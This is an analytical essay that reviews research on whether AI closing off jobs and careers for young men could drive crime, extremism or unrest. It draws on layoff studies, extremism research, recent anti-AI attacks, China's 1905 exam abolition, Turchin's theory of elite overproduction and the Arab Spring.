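Aguiar and colleagues (2018) found that young men reported being happier over the 2000s, even as fewer of them worked, while older men became less satisfied. But a quiet young man may still be unhappy. Costello and Buss think that extreme inceldom looks more like suicidal despair than violence towards others. They point out that romantic failure and feeling like a burden to one's family are the strongest correlates of suicidal thoughts in men, and that many incels report living with their parents and neither working nor studying.

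Teenagers can't get into street fights while they are at their computers, but time online also exposes them to other people's ideas, including those of extremist recruiters.

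## Does losing work or standing lead men to crime or extremism?

Losing a job makes some men more likely to commit crimes, and the effect is strongest among the young. Money seems to be much of the reason, because in the best study unemployment benefits prevented the rise in crime for as long as they lasted. The evidence on extremism is weaker. Extremists who have failed at work are more likely than other extremists to use violence, but it is much less clear that failure at work leads men to join extremist causes. Most of the recent attacks on AI companies and data centres have come from people who hate the technology for reasons other than losing a job.

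### What mass layoffs do to crime

Unemployed men commit more crime than men with jobs, but some may have lost their jobs because they drank or fought. Economists can avoid much of this problem by studying mass layoffs. When a factory closes, its workers lose their jobs however well they behaved, so economists can compare them with similar workers at firms that kept their staff.

*The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) used national records of workers and criminal cases from 2009 to 2017. Losing a job in a mass layoff raised a worker's probability of committing a crime by 23 per cent on average. If ten in every thousand such workers would have faced a criminal case anyway, a layoff would add two or three more. Young workers and those who had not been in the job long accounted for the whole effect. It did not vary with education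 or previous income, so it was no larger for graduates than for labourers.

Crime also rose, though slightly less, among sons who lived with the laid-off worker. The sons' own loss of standing at work cannot explain this, because they were not laid off.

The Brazilian team also tested the effect of unemployment insurance. A worker who has claimed it after one layoff has to wait 16 months before he qualifies again. Workers laid off a few days after the 16-month mark get several months of payments, while otherwise similar workers laid off a few days before it get nothing. Eligibility completely offset the rise in crime, but only until the payments ran out.

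This finding is hard to explain if wounded status drives the crime. A man drawing benefits is still unemployed, and his old colleagues probably think no better of him than of a man without them. Britto and colleagues concluded that the crime came mainly from a shortage of cash and the stress of losing a job, and that extra free time mattered little. Status may also play some part, since benefits let a man go on buying his round at the bar and keep up appearances for a while.

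Danish workers have better protection than Brazilian ones, but layoffs increased crime in Denmark too. *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime* (Bennett and Ouazad, 2020) followed long-serving employees who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1990s. These workers committed more crime afterwards, especially property crime. An early version of the paper put the rise at about half a percentage point in the year of the layoff. The effect was larger in municipalities with more unequal incomes, perhaps because men mind falling behind their neighbours, or because unequal places have more worth stealing.

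Both studies are about people who lost a job, whereas most of the young people AI may be hurting never got one. A school-leaver who has never worked usually can't claim unemployment insurance, because he has paid nothing in. But he also hasn't suffered a sudden drop in income, and his parents may still support him. The Brazilian figures are therefore a weak guide to how he will behave.

### How a failure might become a cause

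Stealing brings in money, but a man who joins an extremist group usually loses his money, his freedom or his life, so a shortage of cash is a poor explanation for joining. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues instead explain it by the wish to matter. Their significance quest theory has three parts: need, narrative and network.

The need is for respect and a sense that one's life counts for something. It becomes urgent when a man loses significance, for example through a dismissal or a public humiliation, or when he sees a chance to gain a great deal of it. The narrative is a story about who is to blame and what a person of worth would do about it. The network is the people who believe the story and will admire him for acting on it. Suppose a bank dismisses a trainee and he feels worthless. He may recover his self-respect by joining rescues if his closest friends run a mountain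 rescue team, but if they spend their evenings discussing which politicians deserve to die, he may look for it among them.

The theory does not predict that failure usually leads to violence. *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* (Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski, 2016) cites research in which people who had suffered became more willing to help others, including outsiders. In one experiment, supporters of a peace movement who were unsure whether the movement accepted them gave it more money than those who felt secure.

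This flexibility makes the theory plausible but hard to test. Almost any unhappy event can count as a loss of significance, and a man with no losses can still want glory. To find evidence against the theory, a researcher has to decide beforehand which setbacks count.

### A study of 1,496 American extremists

Jasko and colleagues used a database of people who had radicalised in the United States, compiled from court documents, newspapers and other public sources. Most had committed a crime for a political or religious cause, and the others had joined a terrorist organisation or a group whose leaders faced charges for ideological violence. They came from the far left, the far right and radical Islamism. Nine in ten were men, and the average age was 34. About 62 per cent had committed violent acts such as murder, assault, armed robbery or kidnapping. The rest had committed non-violent acts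 for the cause, such as money laundering or tax fraud.

The researchers looked for signs of failure in each person's life. Four concerned achievement: unemployment at the time, a patchy work history, low social class and failure to achieve one's ambitions. Four concerned other people: trouble with romantic partners, trouble with friends, expulsion from a group and a fall in social standing. They also recorded abuse and trauma.

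They then combined unemployment, work history and class into a scale from 0 to 1. The odds of having been violent were 4.3 times as high at the top of this scale as at the bottom. Their first model implies that about 48 per cent of extremists with no recorded economic or personal troubles were violent, compared with about 80 per cent of those with the worst economic record. Once they allowed for age, schooling, criminal history and radical friends and relatives, the odds at the top of the scale were 2.8 times those at the bottom. People who had trouble with both partners and friends also had clearly higher odds of violence, about 3.5 times those of people who had trouble with neither.

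Few of these extremists were near the top of the economic scale. Where data were available, 12 per cent were unemployed, 65 per cent were middle class and 63 per cent had gone beyond high school.

The measure closest to status, a fall in social standing, had only a weak link to violence (a correlation of 0.07) that could easily be chance. Expulsion from a group was linked to slightly less violence, perhaps because it also cut people off from comrades who approved of violence. So the study supports a link between violence and doing badly at work, but it does little to show that losing rank explains that link.

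The odds of violence among people whose radical friends kept to legal activism, or to illegal but non-violent acts, were less than half those among people with a violent extremist friend. Non-violent friends may hold a man back, but a man who already dislikes violence may also choose such friends. People with no radical friends did not have clearly lower odds of violence than those with a violent extremist friend, but they made up only 3 per cent of people whose friendships were known. Relatives' views had no clear effect.

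Employment was unknown for 57 per cent of the sample, work history for 68 per cent and social standing for 86 per cent. Jasko and colleagues filled many of the gaps with statistical estimates and left out measures missing for more than 80 per cent of the sample. They found the same pattern when they assumed that anything unrecorded had not happened. Neither approach accounts for the possibility that reporters look harder for failure in the life of a killer than in the life of a tax cheat. If they do, violent people will seem to have failed more often than non-violent people even if they haven't.

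### Why the study can't say how many failed men turn to extremism

The study compares violent extremists with non-violent ones and includes no ordinary men. The comparison that matters for AI is between extremists and ordinary men, and it can point in a different direction. The invented numbers below show how.

| Per million men | Commit any offence for a cause | Of these, violent | Violent share of offenders |
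|---|---|---|---|
| Men doing well at work | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Men who have failed at work | 10 | 8 | 80% |

In this invented country, a man who has failed at work is less likely than a successful man to commit political violence, because failed men are half as likely to take up a cause. A researcher who could see only the offenders would still find that failure quadrupled the odds of violence, much as Jasko and colleagues did. Mass unemployment emptied the political clubs in the Austrian village of Marienthal, which suggests that losing work can reduce political involvement in real life too.

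Even if failure makes men more dangerous, political violence is so rare that hardly any of them will commit it. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which tracks extremism, implies about 73 incidents. Only 35 had a discernible link to an extremist ideology or to subcultures of nihilistic violence. Those subcultures accounted for 16 incidents, more than any ideology, and Islamic State supporters accounted for six.

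The United States has roughly 22 million men in their twenties. Suppose, generously, that a different one of them was behind each of the 73 incidents, that a tenth of these men had failed at work, and that failure made them three times as likely to attack. Then about 18 of the attackers would have failed at work, or one in every 120,000 men who had. If AI doubled the number of men who failed at work and nothing else changed, incidents would rise from 73 to about 85 a year. The additional attacks would be terrible for the victims, but the police could not find the attackers by watching 4.4 million unsuccessful young men.

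That calculation leaves out contagion. The rate among failed men could climb if attackers inspire one another or if a movement starts to recruit and organise. In the terms of Kruglanski's theory, AI might increase men's need for significance, but the size of the danger would depend mainly on the narratives and networks available.

### Lacking respect and craving it

Surveys and experiments can include non-extremists, which partly avoids the problem with Jasko's sample. Wood and Hales (2024), in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, pooled 46 articles with 30,082 participants. They examined four groups of needs: belonging, self-esteem, the respect of others, and a sense of meaning or of fulfilling one's potential. Overall, they found no significant link between these needs and extremism.

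Researchers often mix up whether a person's need is satisfied, for example whether he feels respected, with how strongly he desires the thing. Separating the two changed the results. People whose needs were better satisfied were slightly less extreme, with a correlation of −0.09, while people with stronger desires were more extreme, with a correlation of 0.21. Squaring these figures shows that satisfaction accounts for under 1 per cent of the differences in extremism between people, and desire for about 4 per cent.

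AI could make young men feel less respected, but that feeling has the weaker of the two links to extremism. It is less clear that AI would make them crave respect more, although in Kruglanski's theory a loss awakens that craving. The link also varied with the cause, being positive for Islamist extremism and negative for the far left. Most importantly, Wood and Hales counted extreme beliefs and intentions as well as behaviour, and far more people hold such views than act on them.

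### Terrorists who were neither poor nor uneducated

Studies of known terrorists give little support to the idea that failure at work draws men into terrorism. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) compared 129 members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, who had died in action with other Lebanese of similar ages. Of the dead fighters, 28 per cent came from poor families, compared with 33 per cent of the population, and 47 per cent had at least some secondary schooling, compared with 38 per cent. In a December 2001 poll of Palestinians, support for armed attacks on Israelis was no lower among the educated, and it was somewhat lower among the unemployed than among people with jobs.

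The Hezbollah fighters are an imperfect test because many Lebanese saw them as soldiers resisting an occupation, and their families could expect honour. Armed groups can also choose among volunteers. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argued in *The Quality of Terror* (2005) that an economic slump may produce more volunteers while the organisation still takes the most capable, so the attackers are better educated than the volunteers overall. If that is right, we can learn little from the attackers' backgrounds about how unemployment affects the number of volunteers.

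A lone attacker doesn't have to pass a group's screening. Jasko and colleagues cite research finding that lone terrorists were more likely than the general population to be socially isolated and to be divorced, separated or widowed. Krueger and Malečková's results may therefore apply better to groups like Hezbollah than to a young man who acts alone after reading things online.

Being poor is also different from falling short of what one expected. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog collected biographies of members of violent Islamist groups, mostly from the Muslim world. Among the roughly 200 whose university subject they could trace, about 45 per cent had studied engineering, several times the share expected from the student population. They found that engineering graduates in the Muslim world often fell short of what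 they had expected.

Part of their explanation is blocked ambition. Engineering was one of the hardest and most admired degrees in countries such as Egypt, and governments had promised its graduates a leading part in building a modern nation. From the 1970s, those economies stopped producing enough suitable jobs. A man who had outperformed nearly everyone at school could end up in a minor post or unemployed. In Saudi Arabia, where the economy needed engineers, they were not over-represented among extremists, which fits this account.

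Frustration cannot be the only explanation, though, because engineers were also over-represented among Islamist extremists with degrees who grew up in Western countries, where engineers had good prospects. There were engineers on the far right as well, but rarely on the far left. Gambetta and Hertog suspected that some people drawn to engineering also have a taste for order and clear answers that makes certain ideologies attractive.

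Gambetta and Hertog's research on engineers who joined Islamist movements is probably the closest parallel to AI in the research on terrorism, since the young American men in the jobs most exposed to AI are often software developers and other technical graduates. But Egypt and its neighbours produced hundreds of thousands of engineers, and the research concerns only about a hundred men. Those men also had an Islamist movement to join, which offered an explanation for their humiliation and an organisation that wanted to recruit them.

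### The attacks on AI

Young men angry about AI now have the beginnings of a movement too. Researchers call it anti-technology extremism, the belief that people should use violence to destroy modern technology or some part of it. Its best-known figure is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1996. He had voluntarily given up a career as a mathematics professor at Berkeley.

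Nobody knows how many such attacks there have been. According to Lubrano's *War Against Technology* (2026), there is no comprehensive database, and existing databases often file the attacks under labels such as "anarchist" or "environmentalist". The table summarises the main incidents Lubrano lists from November 2025 to April 2026.

| Date | What happened | Who did it, or stands accused | Apparent reason |
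|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Arson at the building site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France | An anarchist cell | The owner's alleged part in surveillance and in the war in Gaza |
| January 2026 | Burned power cables in Berlin, which cut off 45,000 homes | Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network | Damage to nature from fossil fuels and AI's use of electricity |
| 3 April | Alleged preparation of terrorist acts in Rome | A man of 26 | A wish to return to life before industry |
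| 6 April | Shots fired at a city councillor's home in Indianapolis | Unknown in mid-April | A planned data centre |
| 7 April | Firebombs at a research centre in Pisa and at electrical sites near Bourges, France | Anarchist cells | Links between technology and war |
| 10 April | A firebomb thrown at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | A man of 20 | Fear that AI will wipe out humanity |

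A lost job is not among the reasons in any of these cases. We can infer less from this about the anarchist cells, because their members are anonymous and may well include men without work. The Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, so its campaign began long before chatbots threatened jobs.

The gunman in Indianapolis left a note reading "No data centers" under the doormat. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 14 April that police had not shared details of a suspect or a motive. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, points out that many of the councillor's constituents vocally opposed the data centre and only one responded with violence.

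The most detailed individual case is that of Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of attacking Altman's home. Prosecutors allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside, according to *Beyond Misuse* (Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, 2026). He was reportedly carrying kerosene and a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses. His document discusses "our impending extinction", according to court papers quoted in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). His public defender said that he was autistic and in a mental health crisis, and that prosecutors had overcharged him, according to an Associated Press report on PBS's website (2026).

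Some of this does look like a search for significance. According to Lubrano, the suspect wrote in his manifesto that he had to set an example if he was going to urge others to kill, and had earlier spoken of "Luigi'ing" technology bosses. This was a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024 and has become a folk hero to some people online. Kruglanski and colleagues argue that violence attracts people who want to matter partly because it proves their commitment beyond doubt. But these accounts don't report that he had failed at work, and the fear he stated was that everyone would die.

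Two other cases are less clear. *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) reports that a 23-year-old in Arizona faces charges including arson for allegedly planting a bomb at a substation that serves a data centre. Prosecutors do not have to prove a motive for arson, and he may not have objected to AI. *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (Cathell, 2026) describes the Zizians, an allegedly homicidal American group, as sharing the aim of stopping AI.

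The three men above whose ages are known were 20, 23 and 26. These ages fit the general age pattern of violence, but three men are far too few to show anything about young men and AI.

### Does fear for jobs play any part?

Job loss appears more often in what people say about AI than in the reasons attackers give. In November 2025, the Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, found that one of the most common themes in online hostility to data centres was a call to destroy them before they destroyed people's livelihoods. It suggested that people's beliefs about AI's effect on jobs may matter more than the effect itself. By May 2026, the Soufan Center (2026) was describing economic, environmental and quality-of-life complaints, along with a growing dislike of corporations.

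Many people will excuse violence they would never commit. *Beyond Misuse* cites an Emerson College poll in which 41 per cent of American voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing of the UnitedHealthcare executive at least somewhat acceptable. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that linked fear of technology to support for political violence among American adults. Neither finding is specific to men. *Beyond Misuse* also reports a poll in which women under 50 disliked AI almost as much as young adults in general, while men over 50 were slightly favourable towards it.

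The article argues that AI creates the conditions for violence partly by hiding who is responsible. If a firm stops hiring trainees because a machine can do their work, no manager has wronged any particular young man, and he may turn his anger on whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a councillor who approved a data centre. The article acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people share these grievances and fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them, and it answers that grievance is necessary for such violence but not sufficient. Calling economic grievance necessary seems too strong, given how many of the attackers talked about surveillance, nature or extinction.

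AI has not yet cost many people their jobs, so the absence of men avenging their lost careers is weak evidence about the future. Men with a long-standing ideology were always likely to act first. *A Silent Escalation* (2026), also by Lubrano, lists fear of job loss among the concerns that people mostly raise legally and peacefully, and warns that treating these people as a security threat could push some of them towards the extremists.

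The Luddites, skilled English textile workers, did attack the machines that threatened their living, destroying nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811. They attacked property much more than people, and they had a trade, workmates and a particular employer to blame. A graduate whose job applications have all gone unanswered has none of these, which makes it harder for him to organise a campaign but may not stop him from acting alone.

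## What happened when a route into the elite was closed?

In 1905 the Chinese government abolished the exam that had been ambitious men's main route into the elite for centuries. More men then joined revolutionary groups in the places where the exam had offered the most openings, and the dynasty fell within seven years. This is the closest historical parallel to AI closing careers to young men, because it hurt men who were still trying to rise. But the dynasty was already weak in 1905, and organised revolutionaries were trying to overthrow it.

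### The exam and what a pass brought

The exam had three levels, all testing knowledge of the Confucian classics. The entry level was held twice every three years in the capital of each prefecture, a district smaller than a province. Those who passed joined the gentry, a class exempt from taxes and corporal punishment, and could earn a living by teaching, assisting officials or managing local affairs. Passing the provincial exam, held every three years, qualified a man to be a junior official. The few who passed the national exam could expect high office. Men typically passed the three levels at about 24, 30 and 35.

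Almost any man could enter China's civil service exams, according to *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2015). Clerks copied out every essay before marking so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting, and in 1781 the emperor executed 56 officials for selling degrees. A family needed about 1.5 acres of land to support one candidate. By one estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of households owned that much, and clans often paid for promising boys from poorer families. The sons of the gentry had an advantage, but historians estimate that 40 to 60 per cent of successful candidates had no father or grandfather with a degree.

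The odds were still poor. At least two million men registered for each entry-level exam, and about 30,000 passed. If every sitting had been a fair lottery, a man who tried ten times over 15 years would have had about a one-in-seven chance. There was no limit on age or attempts, so he could keep hoping into middle age. But not every candidate stayed loyal. Hong Xiuquan, who had repeatedly failed the entry-level exam, led the Taiping Rebellion of the 1850s, one of the deadliest civil wars in history.

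### The decree of September 1905

Between 1842 and 1895, China lost wars to Britain, France and Japan, and many intellectuals blamed the civil service exam, which ignored science and engineering. In January 1904 the court approved a plan to phase it out within ten years. Then Japan, which had built modern schools, defeated Russia. On 2 September 1905 the Empress Dowager Cixi endorsed a memorandum that ended the exam at every level. The memorandum admitted that the government could not afford enough modern schools, that China lacked teachers for modern subjects, and that producing men with a modern education would take more than ten years.

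The new system favoured families with money. The government now gave titles and posts to men who had studied abroad, which the gentry could afford for their sons but most other families could not. *The Longer Abolition of the Chinese Imperial Examination System* reports that the government also kept granting exam titles to graduates of modern schools. An education conference in 1911 weakened a proposal to end the practice. Men could therefore still gain the titles after the exam was abolished, but ordinary men could no longer compete for them on anything like equal terms.

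### Comparing places that lost more with places that lost less

The abolition applied to the whole country at once, so Bai and Jia needed a way to tell which places it hurt most. They used the quotas on how many men could pass in each of 262 prefectures. Every county had a set number of places, usually 8, 12, 15 or 20, and the prefecture had a few more to share out. The government had set these numbers in 1724 and revised them only once, because of the Taiping Rebellion, so they were only loosely related to population. Qingzhou had 195 places for 3.8 million people, while Xuzhou had 167 for 4 million, so Qingzhou had 23 per cent more places per head to lose.

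Bai and Jia then found the home prefectures of 1,277 people who had joined any of six revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906. The median age in the largest group, the Chinese Revolutionary Alliance, was 24, about the age at which successful candidates passed the entry-level exam.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much prefectures changed over time. Suppose a prefecture with many places per head had a 10 per cent chance of producing a revolutionary in a given year before the abolition and a 30 per cent chance afterwards, while a prefecture with few places went from 8 to 20 per cent. The chance rose by 20 points in the first and 12 in the second, so the estimated effect is the difference, 8 points. Anything that always made one prefecture more rebellious cancels out, and so does anything that made both more rebellious by the same amount.

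The real estimate was close to the invented one. A prefecture with one standard deviation more places per head, or about twice as many, was 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce at least one revolutionary in a given year after the abolition. That is about 48 per cent of the average probability of 16 per cent. Before 1905, the number of places per head had made no clear difference.

The same gap in quotas went with a chance of an early uprising in 1911 that was five percentage points higher, about a third of the average chance. Bai and Jia took the locations of the uprisings from a map printed in a Tokyo newspaper that November, three weeks after a revolt in Wuchang set off uprisings across the country. This evidence is weaker because there is no earlier period to compare it with.

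Few candidates became revolutionaries. Even if all 1,277 recorded members had sat the exam, they would have been fewer than one in 1,500 of the men who registered for a single sitting. The lists leave out many local followers, and soldiers started the Wuchang revolt. The study therefore supports the view that closing off careers gave a revolutionary movement more recruits, but it cannot show that the dynasty would have survived if the exam had continued.

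### Was the end of the exam really the cause?

Bai and Jia used the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901 to check whether places with generous quotas were simply more rebellious. The rebels were mostly landless peasants who attacked foreigners and Christians. They had little prospect of taking the exam, so quotas should not have affected where they rebelled, and the study found no such effect.

Prefectures with larger quotas might also have differed in some other way that began to matter in 1905, such as their political connections. Bai and Jia therefore looked for instruments, which are factors that affected the quotas but had no other obvious link to revolution. One was the number of small rivers relative to the total length of rivers. Officials tended to draw counties around small rivers, and each county received its own places, so a prefecture with more small rivers usually had a larger quota.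 Qingzhou had 21 small rivers and 11 counties, while Xuzhou had 18 small rivers and 8 counties. The number of small rivers was unrelated to a prefecture's suitability for crops, its climate or its importance for transport.

The other instrument used exam results from the years just before the government introduced regional quotas in 1425–36. Some prefectures happened to do better in the national exam for a generation, perhaps because of a few gifted students, and received larger quotas that lasted for centuries. Using both instruments, Bai and Jia estimated an effect more than twice as large as in their main analysis.

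The timing remains a difficulty because revolutionaries founded the Alliance in August 1905, so a new organisation began recruiting only weeks before the decree ended the exam. Men who joined after 2 September were more likely to come from places with large quotas, but those who joined that July and August were not. This difference supports Bai and Jia, but two months is a short period for comparison.

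### Why did men join the revolutionaries?

Bai and Jia tested four explanations.

| Explanation | What Bai and Jia checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The abolition revealed that the state was failing | Tax revenue, and the effects of earlier crises such as the defeat of 1895 | Revenue did not fall more where quotas were larger, and earlier crises did not have the same effect |
| The existing gentry resisted | Numbers of top degree-holders and senior officials, and how much each area relied on the gentry for relief from floods and droughts | Neither explained the effect of the entry-level quotas |
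| Modern education spread radical ideas | Students in Japan, modern firms and pupils in modern schools | Places that sent more students to Japan produced more revolutionaries, but this was equally true before and after the abolition |
| Would-be members of the elite lost their prospects | Whether quotas still predicted which places produced new members of the elite | They did in 1904, but by 1907 the link was half as strong and could have been chance |

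They favoured the last explanation, which they also set out in a simple model. A man joins the revolutionaries if

*p* × *λ* × (*η*₁ − *η*₀) × (*w*₁ − *w*₀) > *c*

Here *p* is the share of people like him who also join, and *λ* is how easily they can organise. His chance of entering the elite is *η*₁ if the revolution succeeds and *η*₀ if it doesn't happen. The income gap between the elite and ordinary people is *w*₁ − *w*₀, and *c* stands for the drawbacks of joining, including the danger. Suppose he has a 5 per cent chance of rising through a revolution and a 4 per cent chance through the exam. If abolishing the exam cuts that 4 per cent to 1, a revolution improves his chance by four percentage points instead of one. That gives him four times as much reason to join, although he is no angrier and the revolutionaries have promised him nothing new.

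The model also implies that the loss should matter more where people can cooperate easily. Bai and Jia found that the effect of quotas was smaller in prefectures where people spoke several dialects, which makes organising harder.

Liu Dapeng, a member of the village gentry in northern China, wrote in December 1905 that he had heard of many students joining new organisations and feared disaster. Hu Hanmin, a revolutionary leader, later asked who would have followed the revolution if the civil service exam had continued.

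But Bai and Jia knew almost nothing about individual revolutionaries, so they could not check whether the recruits had been preparing for the exam. They found biographies for 63 of the Alliance's leaders. Of the 32 with only a traditional education, 12 joined a revolutionary group before 1905 and 20 joined afterwards. Of the 31 with some modern schooling, 17 joined before and 14 afterwards. This pattern fits their explanation, but it rests on a few dozen leaders. In the published article (2016), they say only that the data "appear most consistent" with harm to would-be elites.

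The study also cannot separate the effect of losing honour from the effect of losing income, because passing the exam brought both. If AI leaves people comfortable but makes their achievements less impressive, the Chinese case is a weaker guide.

### What happened to men who had already passed?

According to *The Making of Bad Gentry* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the abolition also changed how the existing gentry behaved. Local gentry collected extra taxes to pay for public works. While the exam existed, a man caught taking some of the money could lose his right to compete for a higher degree, so those who wanted one had a reason to stay honest. The abolition in 1905 removed that reason.

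Hao and colleagues had no direct record of corruption, so they counted protests against local elites between 1902 and 1911. After the exam's abolition, protests rose more in prefectures where it had offered better prospects. People there may have been angrier for other reasons, such as losing their own prospects, so protests are an imperfect measure of how the gentry behaved.

If the finding is right, closing a career ladder can damage a society even if nobody joins a revolution. For example, the hope of becoming a partner gives a junior accountant one reason to refuse to sign off false accounts, and he loses that reason if he knows the firm will never promote him.

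### Turchin's theory of too many would-be elites

The historian Peter Turchin calls a surplus of would-be elites "elite overproduction" and thinks the frustration it causes recurs across many societies. A surplus can arise because more people qualify or because positions disappear. AI could cause one by eliminating positions, even if the number of graduates did not grow.

In Turchin's theory, elite overproduction is most dangerous when ordinary people's living standards are falling and the state is weakening. Frustrated members of the elite become "counter-elites", who organise other people's discontent. According to Small Wars Journal (2025), they are a serious threat because they have money and contacts in the army, the government and business.

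Turchin uses horses to illustrate the importance of organisation. Between 1900 and 1960, cars and tractors helped cut the number of horses in America from 21 million to 3 million, with no political consequences, because horses have no social power. Men without degrees also lost ground as the economy changed, but they had few leaders, and Turchin thinks they were left to vote for outsiders such as Donald Trump. AI worries him more because it threatens people with advanced degrees, who know how to organise.

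Turchin considers new law graduates the greatest danger in the United States, because a law degree is the surest route to political office for anyone who isn't very rich. The country had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. In data for 2020, about a quarter of the starting salaries that law graduates reported were around $190,000, about half were around $60,000, and almost none were in between. Many of the lower-paid graduates owed $160,000 or more in student debt. Turchin also cites an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. He expects people to adapt eventually, but predicts a severe shock over a decade or so.

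As further evidence for his theory, Turchin names revolutionaries who had trained as lawyers, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. This is weak support, because lawyers are common among politicians of every kind and the list leaves out lawyers who failed to find good jobs and lived quietly. Robespierre was a respected lawyer in Arras before the French Revolution, so he is a poor example of a man shut out of his profession.

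Turchin's best-known success is his 2010 forecast that the United States would become unstable in the 2020s. By 2025 he was saying that AI was reducing the number of elite positions in fields such as law, according to Guardians of Democracy's *The Scholar Who Predicted America's Breakdown Says It's Just Beginning* (2025). The frustration he describes can affect elections without ending in revolution. In a December 2025 essay, listed on his website under *Structural-Demographic Theory*, he linked the socialist Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor of New York to the anger of educated people who could not get into the elite.

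### Objections to Turchin

Many historians distrust general laws of history, because each revolution has its own causes and a theorist can usually find a pattern by choosing which events to count. Some critics also call Turchin's approach deterministic. He replies that he forecasts rising strain rather than particular events. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the forecasts hard to prove wrong.

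In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argues that Turchin never settles what he means by "elite". Sometimes Turchin means people with high incomes, and sometimes people in rare positions such as elected office. Mounk quotes a similar complaint by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama that Turchin's elite may be the top 1 per cent by income, the top 10 per cent or every professional with a degree. Someone who can change the definition will find too many would-be elites in almost any period.

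Mounk also finds Turchin's idea of instability too vague. Turchin's model treats the 1850s to the 1910s, and the 1970s to the present, as America's unstable periods. By that reckoning, the 1980s were less stable than the 1960s, which saw several assassinations and riots in many cities.

Mounk says the theory does not fit the United States if "elite" means people with comfortable incomes. Households headed by someone with a bachelor's degree had a median income of $117,600, and about 5 per cent of recent graduates were unemployed. If "elite" means people in rare positions, such as famous novelists or professors, there have always been more applicants than places, and most who fail can find a decent job elsewhere. He adds that most of Trump's new supporters were working-class voters, not failed professors.

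The income figures are Mounk's strongest evidence, but they predate most of the recent trouble with entry-level hiring. Mounk also accepts that educated people without prospects have destabilised other countries. In 1960, South Korean law schools produced about 18 times as many graduates as the profession could take. That April, student-led protests forced the president to resign, although a rigged election was the immediate cause. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether American graduates are in a similar position. If AI closed most graduate careers, Mounk's evidence of comfortable incomes would no longer apply.

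### Educated people without good jobs before the Arab Spring

The uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 brought down the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya within a year. Campante and Chor's *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution* argues that schooling had expanded faster than good jobs. Of the 20 countries where average years of schooling rose most between 1980 and 2010, eight were in the Arab League. Egypt, Tunisia and Yemen combined large gains in schooling with high unemployment, and all three had mass protests. Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates also had large gains in schooling but low unemployment, and had no mass protests.

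Campante and Chor explain this by opportunity cost, meaning what a person gives up by spending time on politics. Education makes people better at their jobs, but also at organising, arguing and following the news. An engineer with a good job loses a day's pay by going to a demonstration, while an unemployed one loses little. A bad economy should therefore push educated people towards protest more than others, because educated people had more to earn when the economy was good.

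Campante and Chor compared their explanation, based on opportunity cost, with one based on grievance alone. Grievance clearly mattered. In a poll of Egyptians after President Mubarak fell, 64 per cent of those who had protested gave low living standards or a lack of jobs as their main reason, and 19 per cent gave a lack of democracy. But angry people may still stay at home, and Campante and Chor think opportunity cost helps to explain why educated people were more likely to act.

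Their survey evidence fits this. In 40 countries, people with at least some secondary schooling were more willing to attend demonstrations where schooling had grown quickly, but only if unemployment was also high. The pattern was much less clear for voting, which takes little time. In a companion paper, *The People Want the Fall of the Regime*, Campante and Chor found that education and economic underperformance together strongly predicted both protest and changes of leader.

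Free time is not enough by itself, though, as the unemployed villagers of Marienthal showed.

The evidence covers educated people of both sexes. Campante and Chor found a similar pattern when they used men's employment alone, but they did not study young men separately. The 25 to 39 age group, not the 15 to 24 group, had grown in every country with a major uprising. This fits an explanation based on stalled careers better than one based on teenage restlessness.

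Campante and Chor warn that they have not proved cause and effect. Many countries had rising education and high unemployment without an uprising. Among countries with both conditions, 13 of the 19 outside the Middle East changed their leader between 2005 and 2009, compared with two of the eight inside it. Most of the 19 were democracies, where voters may have removed governments that Arab citizens could remove only by revolt. The one similarly undemocratic country outside the region was Kazakhstan, where Campante and Chor said they would not be shocked by instability. More than 200 people died in unrest there in January 2022, but that was a decade later and began with a rise in fuel prices.

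### How far the Chinese case applies to AI

AI is closing careers much more gradually than Cixi's decree did. Every candidate in China learned of the decree within days and knew who was responsible. A student today can see hiring fall in software and train as an electrician or a nurse instead, and it is harder to say who is to blame. The government's 1904 plan to phase out the exam over ten years would have been a closer parallel, but the government abandoned it after 20 months, so nobody knows whether a slower end would have produced fewer revolutionaries.

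The Qing state was also failing before it abolished the exam. It had lost several wars and owed large indemnities, and many Chinese resented its Manchu rulers as outsiders. Disappointed men could join revolutionary groups, which had existed since the 1890s. The United States and western Europe have stronger governments, and people who want to replace them can try elections first. The movements against AI are still small.

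AI could have a wider effect in other ways. Only about 2.5 per cent of Chinese men aged 15 to 49 registered for each entry-level exam, while around half of young Americans go to college. Women could not take the exam, so abolishing it directly disappointed only men, whereas AI may disappoint young women at least as much as young men.

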